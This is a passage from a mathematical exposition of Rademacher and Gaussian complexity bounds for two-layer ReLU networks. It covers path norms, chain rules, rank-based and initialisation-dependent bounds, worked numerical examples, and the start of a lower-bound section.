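On many real data sets the original formula is wrong only by a constant factor. For example, one input coordinate may always be zero, like a pixel in the blank margin of a scanned digit. The distance from that coordinate's column to the longest column is then the length of the longest column, and for d ≥ 2 changing ln d to ln(2d) at most doubles the logarithm.

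The derivation doesn't require the activation to stay between −1 and 1, so the corrected bound also covers the ReLU. If the absolute weights into each unit, including the output, add up to at most A, the corrected bound grows as A², an improvement on the A³ of Bartlett's 1998 bound. For the three-unit network with A = 7, this reduces the rough estimate of the number of examples needed from 80,000 to about 1,700.

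### The path-norm bound

Separate limits on the two layers suit ReLU networks badly, because rescaling can move weight from one layer to the other without changing the function. A better starting point is to rescale every hidden unit to length one. Writing u_j = w_j/‖w_j‖ and using φ(ct) = cφ(t) for positive c,

f(x) = Σ_j v_j‖w_j‖ φ(u_j·x).

The new output weights are v_j‖w_j‖, and their absolute values add up to the path norm. In the three-unit example they are 5, −2 and 1. (Units with w_j = 0 contribute nothing and can be ignored.)

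Now let F be the class of all ReLU networks with path norm at most κ. As before, the best network puts all its weight on one unit, so

G_S(F) = (κ/n) E sup over ‖u‖ = 1 of |Σ_i g_i φ(u·x_i)|.

Extending the supremum from unit vectors to all vectors with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 brings in the zero vector, and the absolute value again costs a factor of 2. The Sudakov–Fernique comparison removes the ReLU, which has Lipschitz constant 1. What remains is the linear class from before with B = 1:

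G_S(F) ≤ (2κ/n) E‖Σ_i g_i x_i‖ ≤ 2κ‖X‖_F/n.

If every input has length at most 1, this is at most 2κ/√n. Neither the width nor the input dimension appears explicitly.

Random signs give the same result, because contraction has constant 1 for them too, and Lei and Xie quote the bound with random signs. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) use Gaussian variables in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*. Their network and path norm both divide the sum over hidden units by m, so the two factors cancel in the conversion to the notation used here.

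The complexity can be estimated directly when the inputs are n perpendicular vectors of length 1, which requires d ≥ n. The best unit with a positive output weight responds only to inputs with positive noise, and its correlation with the noise is the length of the positive part of g, about √(n/2). The same holds for negative output weights and the negative part of g. The complexity is therefore about 0.71κ/√n, so the bound with constant 2 is about 2.8 times too large.

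The bound depends on the ReLU's scaling property. For other activations, Lei and Xie describe an earlier bound that replaces the path norm with Σ_j |v_j|(1 + ‖w_j‖₁). Theorists often set every |v_j| to 1/√m, which makes this sum at least √m even if all the hidden weights are zero.

### Paths, 1-norms and Frobenius norms

The path norm is named after the paths through the network, each of which runs from one input coordinate through one hidden unit to the output. The original version multiplies the absolute weights along each path and sums these products over all paths. For two layers this is κ₁ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖₁, which is 10 in the three-unit example. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, showed that limiting this norm is equivalent to limiting the weights into each unit separately and allowing for rescaling. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization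 Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the norm takes little computation, with one matrix–vector product per layer. For a two-layer network, the norm is the output for an input of all ones after replacing every weight by its absolute value and removing the activation.

Rescaling each unit to 1-norm one and applying the corrected corner bound gives a second limit for ReLU networks:

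G_S(F) ≤ (2κ₁/n) √(2 ln(2d)) · max over k of √(Σ_i x_ik²).

The weights determine whether the 1-norm or the Euclidean bound is smaller. In an example with d = 1,024, each input has length 1 and all its entries have size 1/32. If each hidden unit uses only one input coordinate, κ₁ equals κ and the 1-norm bound is about 8 times smaller than the Euclidean one. If each unit spreads its weight evenly over all coordinates, κ₁ is 32κ and the 1-norm bound is about 4 times larger.

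Limits on Frobenius norms follow from the Euclidean version. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

κ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖ ≤ √(Σ_j v_j²) · √(Σ_j ‖w_j‖²) = ‖v‖ ‖W‖_F.

Networks with ‖W‖_F ≤ A and ‖v‖ ≤ C therefore have path norm at most AC, and their Gaussian complexity is at most 2AC‖X‖_F/n.

For ReLU networks, this class contains the same functions as the class with path norm at most AC, because balancing the two layers, as in the three-unit example, reduces the product of their Frobenius norms to the path norm. The path norm's advantage is therefore in measuring trained networks whose layers are unbalanced.

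The product form extends most directly to deep networks. The 2015 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues multiplies the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by 2 for every layer, because it applies contraction with absolute values once per layer. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) avoids this exponential growth by applying contraction inside an exponential and taking a logarithm at the end, which turns the product of 2s into a sum. For D layers of weights, the resulting constant is √(2D ln 2) + 1. This is about 4.7 for ten layers, compared with 2^10 = 1,024. For two layers it is about 2.67, slightly worse than the 2 obtained directly above.

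Their proof also shows why width has no effect. When the Frobenius norm of a layer is limited, a matrix with a single non-zero row, meaning a single active unit, reaches the supremum. The 2015 paper showed, however, that limiting the p-norm of all the weights together gives width-independent bounds only for p ≤ 2.

Since the path-norm bound holds at every width, it also holds for infinitely wide networks. Liu and colleagues study the Barron space, the set of functions that such networks can represent with a finite path norm. Kernel methods, which fit a linear function of fixed features, are poorly suited to this space. To approximate even one ReLU unit to accuracy ε, they need on the order of ε^(−d) examples, which is exponential in the input dimension d.

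Liu and colleagues also improve slightly on the 1/√n rate. For regression with squared error and a penalty on the path norm, they prove that the excess error falls as n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)). The exponent is about 0.545 for d = 10 but only 0.5005 for d = 1,000, so the gain is negligible for inputs the size of images.

### A worked example

Suppose there are n = 10,000 training examples with inputs of length 1, and the class contains all ReLU networks with path norm at most κ = 10. Then ‖X‖_F = √10,000 = 100, and both complexities are at most 2 · 10 · 100/10,000 = 0.2.

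With margin γ = 1, the random-sign version of the margin bound multiplies this by 2/γ and gives a complexity term of 0.40. The Gaussian version multiplies it by √(2π)/γ and gives 0.50. For δ = 0.05, the confidence term 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) is about 0.04 in both. (It could be 0.012, because the limit of 0.2 holds for every sample of unit-length inputs, so there is no need to estimate the complexity from the observed sample.)

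If a network in this class classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1, its ramp loss on the training set is zero. With probability at least 0.95, its error rate on new data is then at most 0.44 by the first version and 0.54 by the second. If the two classes are equally common, the first bound is barely better than guessing and the second is worse. The extra 25% from the Gaussian route comes entirely from converting Gaussian complexity back to Rademacher complexity, and the conversion has no benefit here.

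| Setting | Complexity term, random signs | Complexity term, through Gaussians | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 10, γ = 1, n = 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Path norm doubled to 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Margin halved to 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| n multiplied by 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Doubling the norm has the same effect on the complexity term as halving the margin, because the term depends on them only through the ratio κ/γ. The term reaches 1 when κ/γ is 25 if the bound uses random signs, or about 20 if it uses Gaussians. Keeping the term constant when the ratio doubles requires four times as many examples. Reducing the random-sign term to 0.01 at κ/γ = 10 would require 16 million examples.

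At n = 10,000, the complexity term with random signs is at least 0.04 for any network with zero ramp loss, which limits how good this bound can be. For an input of length 1, a network with path norm κ has an output of at most κ in absolute value, so its margins are also at most κ. Zero ramp loss requires margins of at least γ, so κ/γ ≥ 1.

The path norm of an actual network may grow with width. If every output weight is ±1/√m and every w_j has length 1, the path norm is √m. With 10,000 hidden units, the path norm is 100 and the random-sign term in the example would be 4. Random starting weights can make the path norm this large before training begins, so later bounds measure each w_j from its starting value.

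### Where Gaussian noise does more

The advantage of Gaussian noise is that its distribution does not change under rotation. Each function in a class gives a vector of n values on the sample, and rotating all these vectors together does not change the Gaussian complexity, though it can change the Rademacher complexity. For example, when n = 2, the pair of vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has an expected largest correlation with random signs of 1, before dividing by n. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), which raises the value to √2. With Gaussian noise, the value is about 1.13 before and after the rotation.

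Contraction is therefore more general for Gaussians than for random signs. With random signs, the basic rule covers a Lipschitz function applied to each example's value separately. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, notes that the Gaussian rule holds for any map between Euclidean spaces that stretches distances by at most a factor of Λ, even if it mixes the values of different examples. A rotation has Λ = 1, so the example above shows that this rule does not hold for random signs.

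In a neural network, each layer is such a map, but training also chooses the map. Maurer's chain rule deals with this. Let Y be the set of all possible hidden-layer outputs on the sample, with each element listing the m hidden values for all n examples. Let F be the set of possible output layers. Write Γ(Y) for the expected supremum of g·y over y in Y, without division by n. Then

Γ(F(Y)) ≤ C₁ Λ Γ(Y) + C₂ D(Y) ρ(F) + Γ(F(y₀)).

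Here Λ is the largest Lipschitz constant in F, D(Y) is the largest distance between two elements of Y, y₀ is any fixed element of Y, and C₁ and C₂ are universal constants. The quantity ρ(F) measures how well the differences f(y) − f(y′) can match noise, relative to the distance between y and y′:

ρ(F) = sup over y ≠ y′ of E sup over f in F of g·(f(y) − f(y′))/‖y − y′‖.

The first term is the complexity of the hidden layer, which the output layer can magnify by at most Λ. The other two terms measure the complexity of the output layer and depend on the hidden layer only through D(Y) and y₀. If F contains a single function, the rule reduces to contraction, up to a constant. If Y contains a single element, only the last term remains.

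To prove the rule, Maurer considers how the best correlation available to the output layer changes from one y to another. Gaussian concentration shows that this change rarely exceeds its expected upper limit by much more than Λ‖y − y′‖. Chaining then approximates each element of Y in finer and finer steps and adds up the changes between them. The proof relies on Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem, by which the resulting bound is at most a constant times Γ(Y).

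This theorem has no equally direct counterpart for random signs. Chu and Raginsky (2023) proved a version for signs in *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes*, but they needed Bednorz and Latała's decomposition, and their rule replaces Y with an auxiliary set in some terms. Converting Maurer's result directly would have added a factor of order √(ln N), where N is the number of noise variables.

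Chu and Raginsky also bound how much a very flexible output layer would contribute to the complexity. If the layer could be any function of k hidden values with a bounded Lipschitz constant, this bound would fall only like n^(−1/k) for k > 2. With ten hidden units, 100 times as much data would reduce it by a factor of about 1.6.

### Rank-based bounds

The chain rule does worse than the path-norm argument on a two-layer ReLU network. Take all networks with given limits on ‖W‖_F and ‖v‖. The hidden layer has m outputs per example, and the rule attaches separate noise to each of them, so Γ(Y) can be as large as √m ‖W‖_F ‖X‖_F. The output layer has Λ ≤ ‖v‖ and ρ(F) ≤ ‖v‖. The ReLU never increases lengths, so D(Y) is at most 2‖W‖_σ‖X‖_F, where ‖W‖_σ is the spectral norm. Choosing y₀ = 0 removes the last term. The result is

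G_S(F) ≤ (‖v‖ ‖X‖_F/n) · (C₁ √m ‖W‖_F + 2C₂ ‖W‖_σ),

in which every norm stands for its limit over the class. Compared with the Frobenius-product bound, the leading term is larger by a factor of C₁√m/2. Maurer found the same dependence on width when he applied the rule to a two-layer kernel model, and acknowledged that the result suits only hidden layers of rather low dimension.

Pinto and colleagues used the chain rule for networks whose weight matrices have low rank. The output of a matrix W of rank r depends on only r independent combinations of the input coordinates, and training often produces matrices that are close to low rank. For one hidden layer, their bound is the one above with the second term multiplied by √(2r). (The printed theorem also counts the output layer's rank in this factor, which would make r equal to 1 for a single output, but the proof supports only the hidden layer's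 rank.) The direct calculation of D(Y) above shows that the factor is unnecessary. Without it, rank enters only through the inequality ‖W‖_F ≤ √r ‖W‖_σ, which can be used equally well in the Frobenius-product bound.

For example, with 1,000 hidden units, r = 10, ‖W‖_σ = ‖v‖ = 1, and 10,000 inputs of length 1, the Frobenius-product bound on the complexity is about 0.06. The leading term of the chain-rule bound is C₁ · √1,000 · √10/100 = C₁. Maurer describes the constants as "rather large", and *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) puts C₁ at 11 or more, so the chain-rule bound is at least 170 times larger than the Frobenius-product bound.

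Pinto and colleagues were mainly interested in deep networks, where a product of Frobenius norms can introduce a factor of √r at every layer. The chain rule avoids this but introduces a factor of C₁ at every layer. With C₁ = 11, this improves the bound for very deep networks only if r is above 121. They conjecture that the factor's exponential growth with depth is an artefact of the proof.

Ledent and colleagues obtain rank-sensitive bounds without the chain rule, by counting how many networks it takes to approximate every network in the class. Their bounds have an adjustable exponent p for each layer, and larger values of p give more weight to the norms. When p is near 0, the bound for one hidden layer is of order √(r(m + d)/n), ignoring logarithms, where r(m + d) is roughly the number of free parameters in a rank-r matrix. With d = 1,000 in the example above, this bound is about 1.4 before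 constants and logarithms, so it is already vacuous.

The chain-rule bound has also been computed for a trained network, though not a two-layer one. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) extends Pinto and colleagues' result to Bayesian networks, which keep a probability distribution over weights and average the predictions. The averaged predictor is a weighted average of ordinary networks, so by Bartlett and Mendelson's rule the class of such predictors is no more complex than the class of ordinary networks. For a recurrent network that forecasts air pollution in Beijing, the bound was 45.56 at full rank and 18.97 at low rank. Toure and Stephens also calculated a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on how far training moves the distribution over weights from one fixed in advance. It was below 1 for ranks up to about 11.

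## Bounds that measure weights from their random starting values

The path-norm bound 2κ/√n does not contain the width, but a wide network has a large path norm even before training. Kaiming initialisation is a standard way to draw the starting weights W0. Its most common form draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Each w_j then has length about √2, and the output weights have an average absolute value of about 0.80√(2/m). The path norm is therefore about 1.6√m, which is 13 for a network with 64 hidden units and 817 for one with 2^18.

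For Lei and Xie's 13,007 images of digits, scaled to length 1, the margin bound with γ = 1 has a complexity term of 4κ/√n. In the wider network, this term is already about 29 before training starts.

*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019) describes the same problem for layers with d inputs and d units. A d-by-d matrix of independent entries with variance 1/d has a spectral norm of order 1 but a Frobenius norm of about √d. For networks whose layers have Frobenius norm at most R, the paper's bound requires a number of examples proportional to dR². Setting R = √d makes this d², the number of weights in a layer. But training often changes the matrix by much less than √d, so R can be much smaller if it limits the change W − W0 instead of W. Neyshabur and colleagues likewise attribute the larger weight norms of wider trained networks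 to their random starting weights.

A theorem can treat the starting weights W0 as fixed because they are drawn independently of the training examples. It could not do so for weights from earlier training on the same examples.

### Why rescaling no longer works

The proof of the path-norm bound rescales each w_j to length one and multiplies the output weight by the original length. This step fails for changes from a non-zero start, because the effect on the unit's output is not proportional to the size of the change. For example, let w_j⁰ be the starting weights of unit j, and suppose that w_j⁰·x = 1. If training changes w_j·x by −2, the unit's output falls from 1 to φ(−1) = 0. A change half as large also lowers the output by 1, since φ(0) = 0.

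Limiting only the changes in the hidden weights is also not enough. If the hidden weights stay at their starting values, the sum of |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖ is zero whatever the output weights are. But the network can still produce any weighted combination of its m starting units by varying the output weights, and with enough units these combinations can fit any labels. A bound therefore needs a second term that limits the output weights and accounts for the functions the hidden units compute at the start.

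For a single unit with a fixed output weight, the complexity bound does not depend on the starting weights w_j⁰. Contraction removes the ReLU, and the term containing the starting weights, w_j⁰·(Σ σ_i x_i), averages to zero. The class of all φ(w·x) with ‖w − w_j⁰‖ ≤ β therefore has complexity at most β‖X‖_F/n.

### One hidden unit at a time

Neyshabur and colleagues give each hidden unit its own two limits. The "unit impact" α_j limits |v_j|, and the "unit capacity" β_j limits the distance ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖. For a network with one output, the derivation is short. Because the limits are separate, every unit can respond to the noise independently of the others, and the supremum over networks is a sum of suprema over units:

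n R_S(F) = Σ_j α_j E sup over w_j of |Σ_i σ_i φ(w_j·x_i)|.

Now split φ(w_j·x_i) into the starting value φ(w_j⁰·x_i) and the change φ(w_j·x_i) − φ(w_j⁰·x_i).

The starting value involves no choice of weights, so its expected correlation with the noise is at most the square root of the expected square, √(Σ_i φ(w_j⁰·x_i)²). For the change, the absolute value costs a factor of 2, because the choice w_j = w_j⁰ makes the change zero. Contraction and the linear bound then give 2β_j‖X‖_F. Adding up the units gives

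R_S(F) ≤ (1/n) Σ_j α_j [2β_j‖X‖_F + √(Σ_i φ(w_j⁰·x_i)²)].

The same steps work for Gaussian noise, so G_S(F) has the same bound. For the ramp loss, contraction multiplies the bound by 1/γ. Neyshabur and colleagues use random signs and a longer proof that removes the loss and both layers together, one training example at a time. Their bound covers networks with several outputs, but for a single output it has a constant of 2√2 + 2 ≈ 4.8 in place of both the 2 and the 1 above. It also has w_j⁰·x_i in place of φ(w_j⁰·x_i), which for the ReLU makes the bound larger or leaves it unchanged.

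The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the sum over units into norms of whole layers. Let h₀ be the root mean square length of the hidden layer's output vector φ(W0x_i) over the training inputs, before training. If every input has length 1, then

R_S(F) ≤ (‖α‖/√n)(2‖β‖ + h₀).

Here ‖α‖ limits the Euclidean norm of the output weights, and ‖β‖ limits the Frobenius norm of W − W0. For the ReLU, h₀ is at most the spectral norm ‖W0‖_σ, which appears in several of the published bounds.

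### The cost of 2m separate limits

The limits α_j and β_j that a trained network needs are known only after training. For a single norm, a union bound over a grid of whole numbers solves this and barely loosens the result, but here there are 2m norms. Even with only two possible values per limit, there are 2^(2m) combinations. A union bound over N combinations adds a term of order √(ln N/n), which in this case is √(m/n).

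Neyshabur and colleagues reduce the number of combinations as far as they can. They cover all output-weight vectors of a given length with boxes, where each box specifies one limit per unit, and do the same for the unit capacities. At most e^(5m) boxes are enough for each. The resulting theorem holds for every two-layer ReLU network at once. For unit-length inputs and a fixed number of outputs, it bounds the gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

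‖v‖(‖W − W0‖_F + ‖W0‖_σ)/(γ√n) + √(m/n).

Including constants, the last term is 3√((5m + ln(γ√n/δ))/n). For 2^18 hidden units and 13,007 examples, it is about 30, however little the weights moved. With that many examples, it is below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 290 hidden units. Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that the term might be an artefact of their proof.

The same paper also proves a version of the bound that almost removes the last term. It replaces the Frobenius norms with norms that give more weight to the largest units, controlled by an exponent p ≥ 2, and the last term becomes roughly √(e^(−p) m/n). With p = ln m, this term is about 0.15 in the example above, but the leading constant of the other terms is about seven times larger. If all units move equally far, the new norm of W − W0 equals the Frobenius norm. If only one unit moves, the new norm is larger by a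 factor of √m/e, or about 188 for 2^18 units.

### Compressing the change in each unit

Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, removed the √(m/n) term without changing the norms. For any activation with Lipschitz constant K that acts on each unit separately, and for unit-length inputs, they bound the gap by a quantity of order

K‖v‖(‖W − W0‖_F + ‖W0‖_σ)/√n,

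apart from logarithms, including a logarithm of the width. This extended to non-zero W0 a result that Vardi and colleagues had proved for W0 = 0. The 2019 paper covered deeper networks and a wide range of activations, such as the sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU, but not the ReLU itself.

Their method counts the bits needed to describe a function approximately, rather than using Rademacher or Gaussian complexity. An approximate description of f is a random function whose average at each sample input equals the value of f there, and whose variance is at most 1. If b bits on average are enough to transmit such a description of any function in the class, the generalisation gap is at most of order √(b/n), again ignoring logarithmic factors. This resembles the bound for a finite class, because b bits can distinguish only 2^b functions.

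A linear function w·x is easy to describe, because a random vector ŵ with average w gives w·x on average. The ReLU φ introduces a bias. If w·x = 0 and ŵ·x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then φ(ŵ·x) averages 0.5, while φ(w·x) is 0.

Daniely and Granot correct the bias with a sequence of increasingly accurate descriptions ŵ_1, ŵ_2, .... The sender chooses level i with probability 2^(−i) and transmits 2^i times the difference between φ(ŵ_i·x) and φ(ŵ_(i−1)·x). At the first level, the starting function φ(w_j⁰·x) replaces φ(ŵ_0·x). On average, the intermediate terms cancel. A last level, chosen with probability about 1/n, corrects the remaining bias separately at each of the n inputs. This level needs at least n bits, but the sender uses it so rarely that it adds little to the average number of bits.

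Describing the change in unit j with variance v_j² takes about ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖² bits. If ‖v‖ = 1, the variances add up to 1 and the bits to about ‖W − W0‖_F². The proof doesn't need a limit for each unit, so it avoids the union bound that would loosen the result. Lei and Xie point out that the constants and logarithms are hard to track, which makes the bound difficult to compute for a trained network. The bound also requires an activation that acts on each unit separately, since Daniely and Granot construct one that mixes units and makes the number of examples needed grow in proportion to the width.

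### Smooth activations and no width at all

Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, removed even the logarithms of the width and the input dimension. They assume that φ(0) = 0 and the activation is smooth, meaning that its slope φ′ has a finite Lipschitz constant μ. Tanh is smooth in this sense, with μ ≈ 0.77, but the ReLU is not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

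For unit-length inputs, and provided that the limit R_W on ‖W − W0‖_F is at least 2, their bound on the Rademacher complexity is of order

(1/√n)[1 + ‖v‖(K‖W0‖_σ + (K + μ)R_W(1 + ‖W0‖_σ))],

apart from logarithms of n and of the norms. Here ‖v‖ stands for its limit over the class. They do not know whether smoothness is necessary.

This bound multiplies the distance from initialisation by the spectral norm of W0, whereas the bound of Daniely and Granot adds the two. The difference can be large. A Gaussian W0 with entries of variance 2/d has a spectral norm of about √2(1 + √(m/d)). For m = 2^18 hidden units and d = 1,024 inputs, this is about 24, so the distance is multiplied by 25, whereas ln m is only 12.5. The bound is independent of the width only if the spectral norm of W0 does not grow with the width, which depends on how W0 is scaled.

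### The path norm measured from initialisation

Lei and Xie combine the distance from initialisation with the path norm. Their initialisation-based path norm is

κ₀ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖.

With several outputs, |v_j| becomes the sum of the absolute weights from unit j to all the outputs. The class considered here consists of one-output networks with ‖W − W0‖_F ≤ R_W, ‖v‖ ≤ R_V and an initialisation-based path norm of at most κ₀. The proof works for any activation with Lipschitz constant K.

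As before, the first step separates the starting functions from the changes. The starting functions form a linear class with weights v, and they contribute at most R_V h₀/√n to the Rademacher complexity. For the changes, let

Δ_j(w) = Σ_i σ_i [φ(w·x_i) − φ(w_j⁰·x_i)]

be the correlation with the noise when unit j moves from w_j⁰ to w. The aim is to bound Σ_j v_j Δ_j(w_j) by κ₀ times a quantity that hardly depends on the width. Multiplying and dividing each term by the distance moved gives

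Σ_j v_j Δ_j(w_j) ≤ κ₀ · max over j of |Δ_j(w_j)|/‖w_j − w_j⁰‖.

For a ReLU network with W0 = 0, the ratio depends only on the direction in which the unit moves. With a non-zero start, it also depends on the distance, so the proof has to control the ratio at every distance.

Lei and Xie choose a radius a and first consider units that moved farther than a. They divide the distances into shells, from a to 2a, from 2a to 4a, and so on up to R_W. Within a shell from r to 2r, dividing Δ_j(w) by r instead of the exact distance increases the ratio by at most a factor of 2. Contraction bounds the expected largest value of Δ_j(w) over the ball of radius 2r by 2rK‖X‖_F. Dividing by r gives a bound of 2K‖X‖_F for every shell.

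The maximum runs over m units, T shells and two signs, so the proof needs the complexity of a union of 2mT classes. Each class's maximum correlation with the noise rarely exceeds its mean by much. The largest of N such correlations exceeds the largest mean by an amount of order √(ln N), as with the maximum of N Gaussian variables. Here N = 2mT, so the width m enters only through the square root of a logarithm. The size of the fluctuations depends on the largest length of a vector of function values on the sample. For these ratios, that length is at most K‖X‖_σ, where ‖X‖_σ is the spectral norm of the data matrix.

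**Units that moved little.** Covering distances down to zero would take infinitely many shells, so a different argument handles the units that moved at most a. For each such unit, the largest |Δ_j(w)| has a mean of at most 2aK‖X‖_F. Its variance is at most a²K²‖X‖_F² by the Efron–Stein inequality, which adds up the effects of the individual signs. Its expected square is therefore at most 5a²K²‖X‖_F². By Cauchy–Schwarz, these units contribute at most √(5m) a R_V K‖X‖_F in total. Setting a = κ₀/(√m R_V) cancels the factor of √m and makes this bound √5 Kκ₀‖X‖_F.

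Adding the three parts and dividing by n gives the complexity theorem:

R_S(F) ≤ R_V h₀/√n + (Kκ₀/n)[(2 + √5)‖X‖_F + c_m‖X‖_σ],

where

c_m = 2√2 (1 + 1/(2 ln(2m))) √(ln(2mT)) and T = ⌈log₂(2R_W R_V √m/κ₀)⌉.

If κ₀ = R_W R_V, increasing the width from 64 to 2^18 raises c_m only from 7.8 to 11.5.

Lei and Xie first state the theorem for a class that limits only R_W and R_V. The largest path norm in that class is exactly R_W R_V, so the path norm has no advantage over the product of Frobenius norms. They then add the separate limit on κ₀, which gives the path norm an advantage without changing the proof.

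### From the class to a trained network

Three norms now describe the class, so the whole-number grid needs only three dimensions instead of 2m. This is how Lei and Xie avoid the √(m/n) term. For a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1/γ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every one-output network satisfies

L(f) − L_S(f) ≤ (2/γ)[(‖v‖ + 1)h₀/√n + (K(κ₀ + 1)/n)((2 + √5)‖X‖_F + c‖X‖_σ)] + 3√(ln(2q/δ)/(2n)).

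Here κ₀ is the network's own initialisation-based path norm, and c is c_m with the rounded norms in its inner logarithm. The product of r(r + 1) over the three values r = ‖W − W0‖_F + 1, ‖v‖ + 1 and κ₀ + 1 is q. For several outputs, the first two terms are multiplied by √2, and the starting-weight term is also multiplied by the square root of the number of outputs.

The table below compares the bounds for unit-length inputs, one output, K = 1 and γ = 1. It omits constants, logarithms and a common factor of 1/√n.

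| Result | Activation | Main terms | Explicit width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | ReLU | ‖v‖(‖W − W0‖_F + ‖W0‖_σ) + √m | √m |
| Daniely and Granot | Lipschitz, unit by unit | ‖v‖(‖W − W0‖_F + ‖W0‖_σ) | logarithmic |
| Magen and Shamir | Lipschitz and smooth, φ(0) = 0 | 1 + ‖v‖(‖W0‖_σ + ‖W − W0‖_F(1 + ‖W0‖_σ)) | none |
| Lei and Xie | Lipschitz, unit by unit | ‖v‖h₀ + κ₀ | logarithmic |

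Like the ordinary path norm, κ₀ is at most the product of the layers' norms, ‖v‖ ‖W − W0‖_F. It can be far smaller, for example when the output weights are spread evenly but only one unit moves. In the first step of gradient descent, however, units with large output weights tend to move farthest, because the gradient for w_j is proportional to v_j. If the distances were exactly proportional to |v_j|, κ₀ would equal the product. After light training, κ₀ may therefore be only slightly smaller than the product, and the bound's main advantages would be its explicit constants and the lack of a √m term.

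The constants are larger than in the standard path-norm bound. In the worst case, when all inputs point in the same direction, ‖X‖_σ equals ‖X‖_F and the multiplier on κ₀‖X‖_F/n is about 15.8 for 2^18 units, compared with 2 in the standard bound. If the starting-weight term is ignored, measuring from initialisation helps in that case only if it reduces the path norm by a factor of at least about 8. For inputs spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, ‖X‖_σ is ‖X‖_F/32 and the multiplier falls to about 4.6.

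Using Gaussian noise instead of random signs would reduce the worst-case factor. The same proof works, and the usual concentration inequality for Gaussian variables is stronger than the one Lei and Xie use for random signs. It replaces c_m with √(2 ln(2mT)), which lowers the value from 11.5 to about 5.6. Converting back to Rademacher complexity multiplies the bound by the usual factor of 1.25, but the worst-case factor still falls from 15.8 to about 12.3. The stronger inequality doesn't reduce the starting-weight term, so the conversion makes that term 25% larger.

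### How the starting-weight term grows

The term ‖V‖_F h₀/√n is the part of the bound that would remain if the hidden-layer weights stayed at their starting values. Here V is the matrix of output weights, and ‖V‖_F is ‖v‖ when there is one output. Lei and Xie state that under Kaiming initialisation, the factor multiplying ‖V‖_F does not increase with the width. Whether this is true depends on which convention for the initialisation is used.

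Suppose the entries of W0 are independent Gaussians with variance s², and every input has length 1. Each w_j⁰·x_i is then Gaussian with variance s². The ReLU sets half of its distribution to zero, which leaves an expected square of s²/2. Summing over m units gives h₀ ≈ s√(m/2), so the starting-weight term is about

‖V‖_F s√(m/(2n)).

Kaiming initialisation sets s² to 2 divided by either the layer's number of inputs or its number of outputs. For the hidden layer, s² is therefore 2/d or 2/m.

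- With s² = 2/d, the term is about ‖V‖_F √(m/(dn)), which grows as the square root of the width.
- With s² = 2/m, the term is about ‖V‖_F/√n, which does not depend on the width except through ‖V‖_F.

For 13,007 examples and 1,024 inputs, the factor multiplying ‖V‖_F is as follows.

| Hidden units | Variance 2/d | Variance 2/m |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 1,024 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 16,384 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
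| 262,144 | 0.140 | 0.009 |

Lei and Xie do not specify their convention. They used PyTorch, which by default divides by the number of inputs, and this would make the factor grow with the width.

The complete starting-weight term also depends on the output layer. With one output, ‖V‖_F starts at about √2 if the output weights have variance 2/m, where m is the layer's number of inputs. Dividing by the number of outputs instead gives a variance of 2, and ‖V‖_F starts at about √(2m). Dividing by inputs in both layers, or by outputs in both, therefore makes the term grow like √m unless training shrinks the output weights. The term stays constant only if both layers use variance 2/m, which means dividing by outputs in the hidden layer and by inputs in the output layer.

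Even when h₀ grows, it is smaller than the spectral norm ‖W0‖_σ used in the earlier bounds. With variance 2/d and 64 hidden units, ‖W0‖_σ is about 1.77 and h₀ is 0.25, so the starting-weight term is about seven times smaller. At 2^18 units the values are about 24 and 16, so the term is only 1.5 times smaller.

Whether the final bound is vacuous can depend on the variance convention for the starting weights. Take 2^18 hidden units, ‖v‖ = √2, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose training ends with ‖W − W0‖_F = κ₀ = 1. In the worst case for ‖X‖_σ, the path-norm term is about 0.56, half of which comes from the "+1" in κ₀ + 1, and the confidence term is about 0.06. With variance 2/m, the starting-weight term adds 0.04, and the bound on the gap is about 0.66. With variance 2/d, the starting-weight term adds 0.68, and the bound is about 1.29.

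## Proofs of what these bounds cannot avoid

A lower bound on a class's complexity limits how much a better proof could improve the upper bound. The usual way to prove a lower bound is to find a simpler class inside the network class and compute its complexity, since adding functions to a class cannot lower the supremum that defines its complexity.

### The linear functions inside a ReLU network

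For the ReLU, t = φ(t) − φ(−t) for every number t. Two hidden units with opposite weights can therefore compute a linear function:

a(u·x) = aφ(u·x) − aφ(−u·x).

If u has length 1 and a is positive, this network has path norm 2a. The class of ReLU networks with at least two hidden units and path norm at most κ thus contains every linear function w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ κ/2. That linear class has Rademacher complexity (κ/(2n)) E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖. By the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, the expected length is at least ‖X‖_F/√2, and so

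R_S(F) ≥ κ‖X‖_F/(2√2 n) ≈ 0.35 κ‖X‖_F/n.

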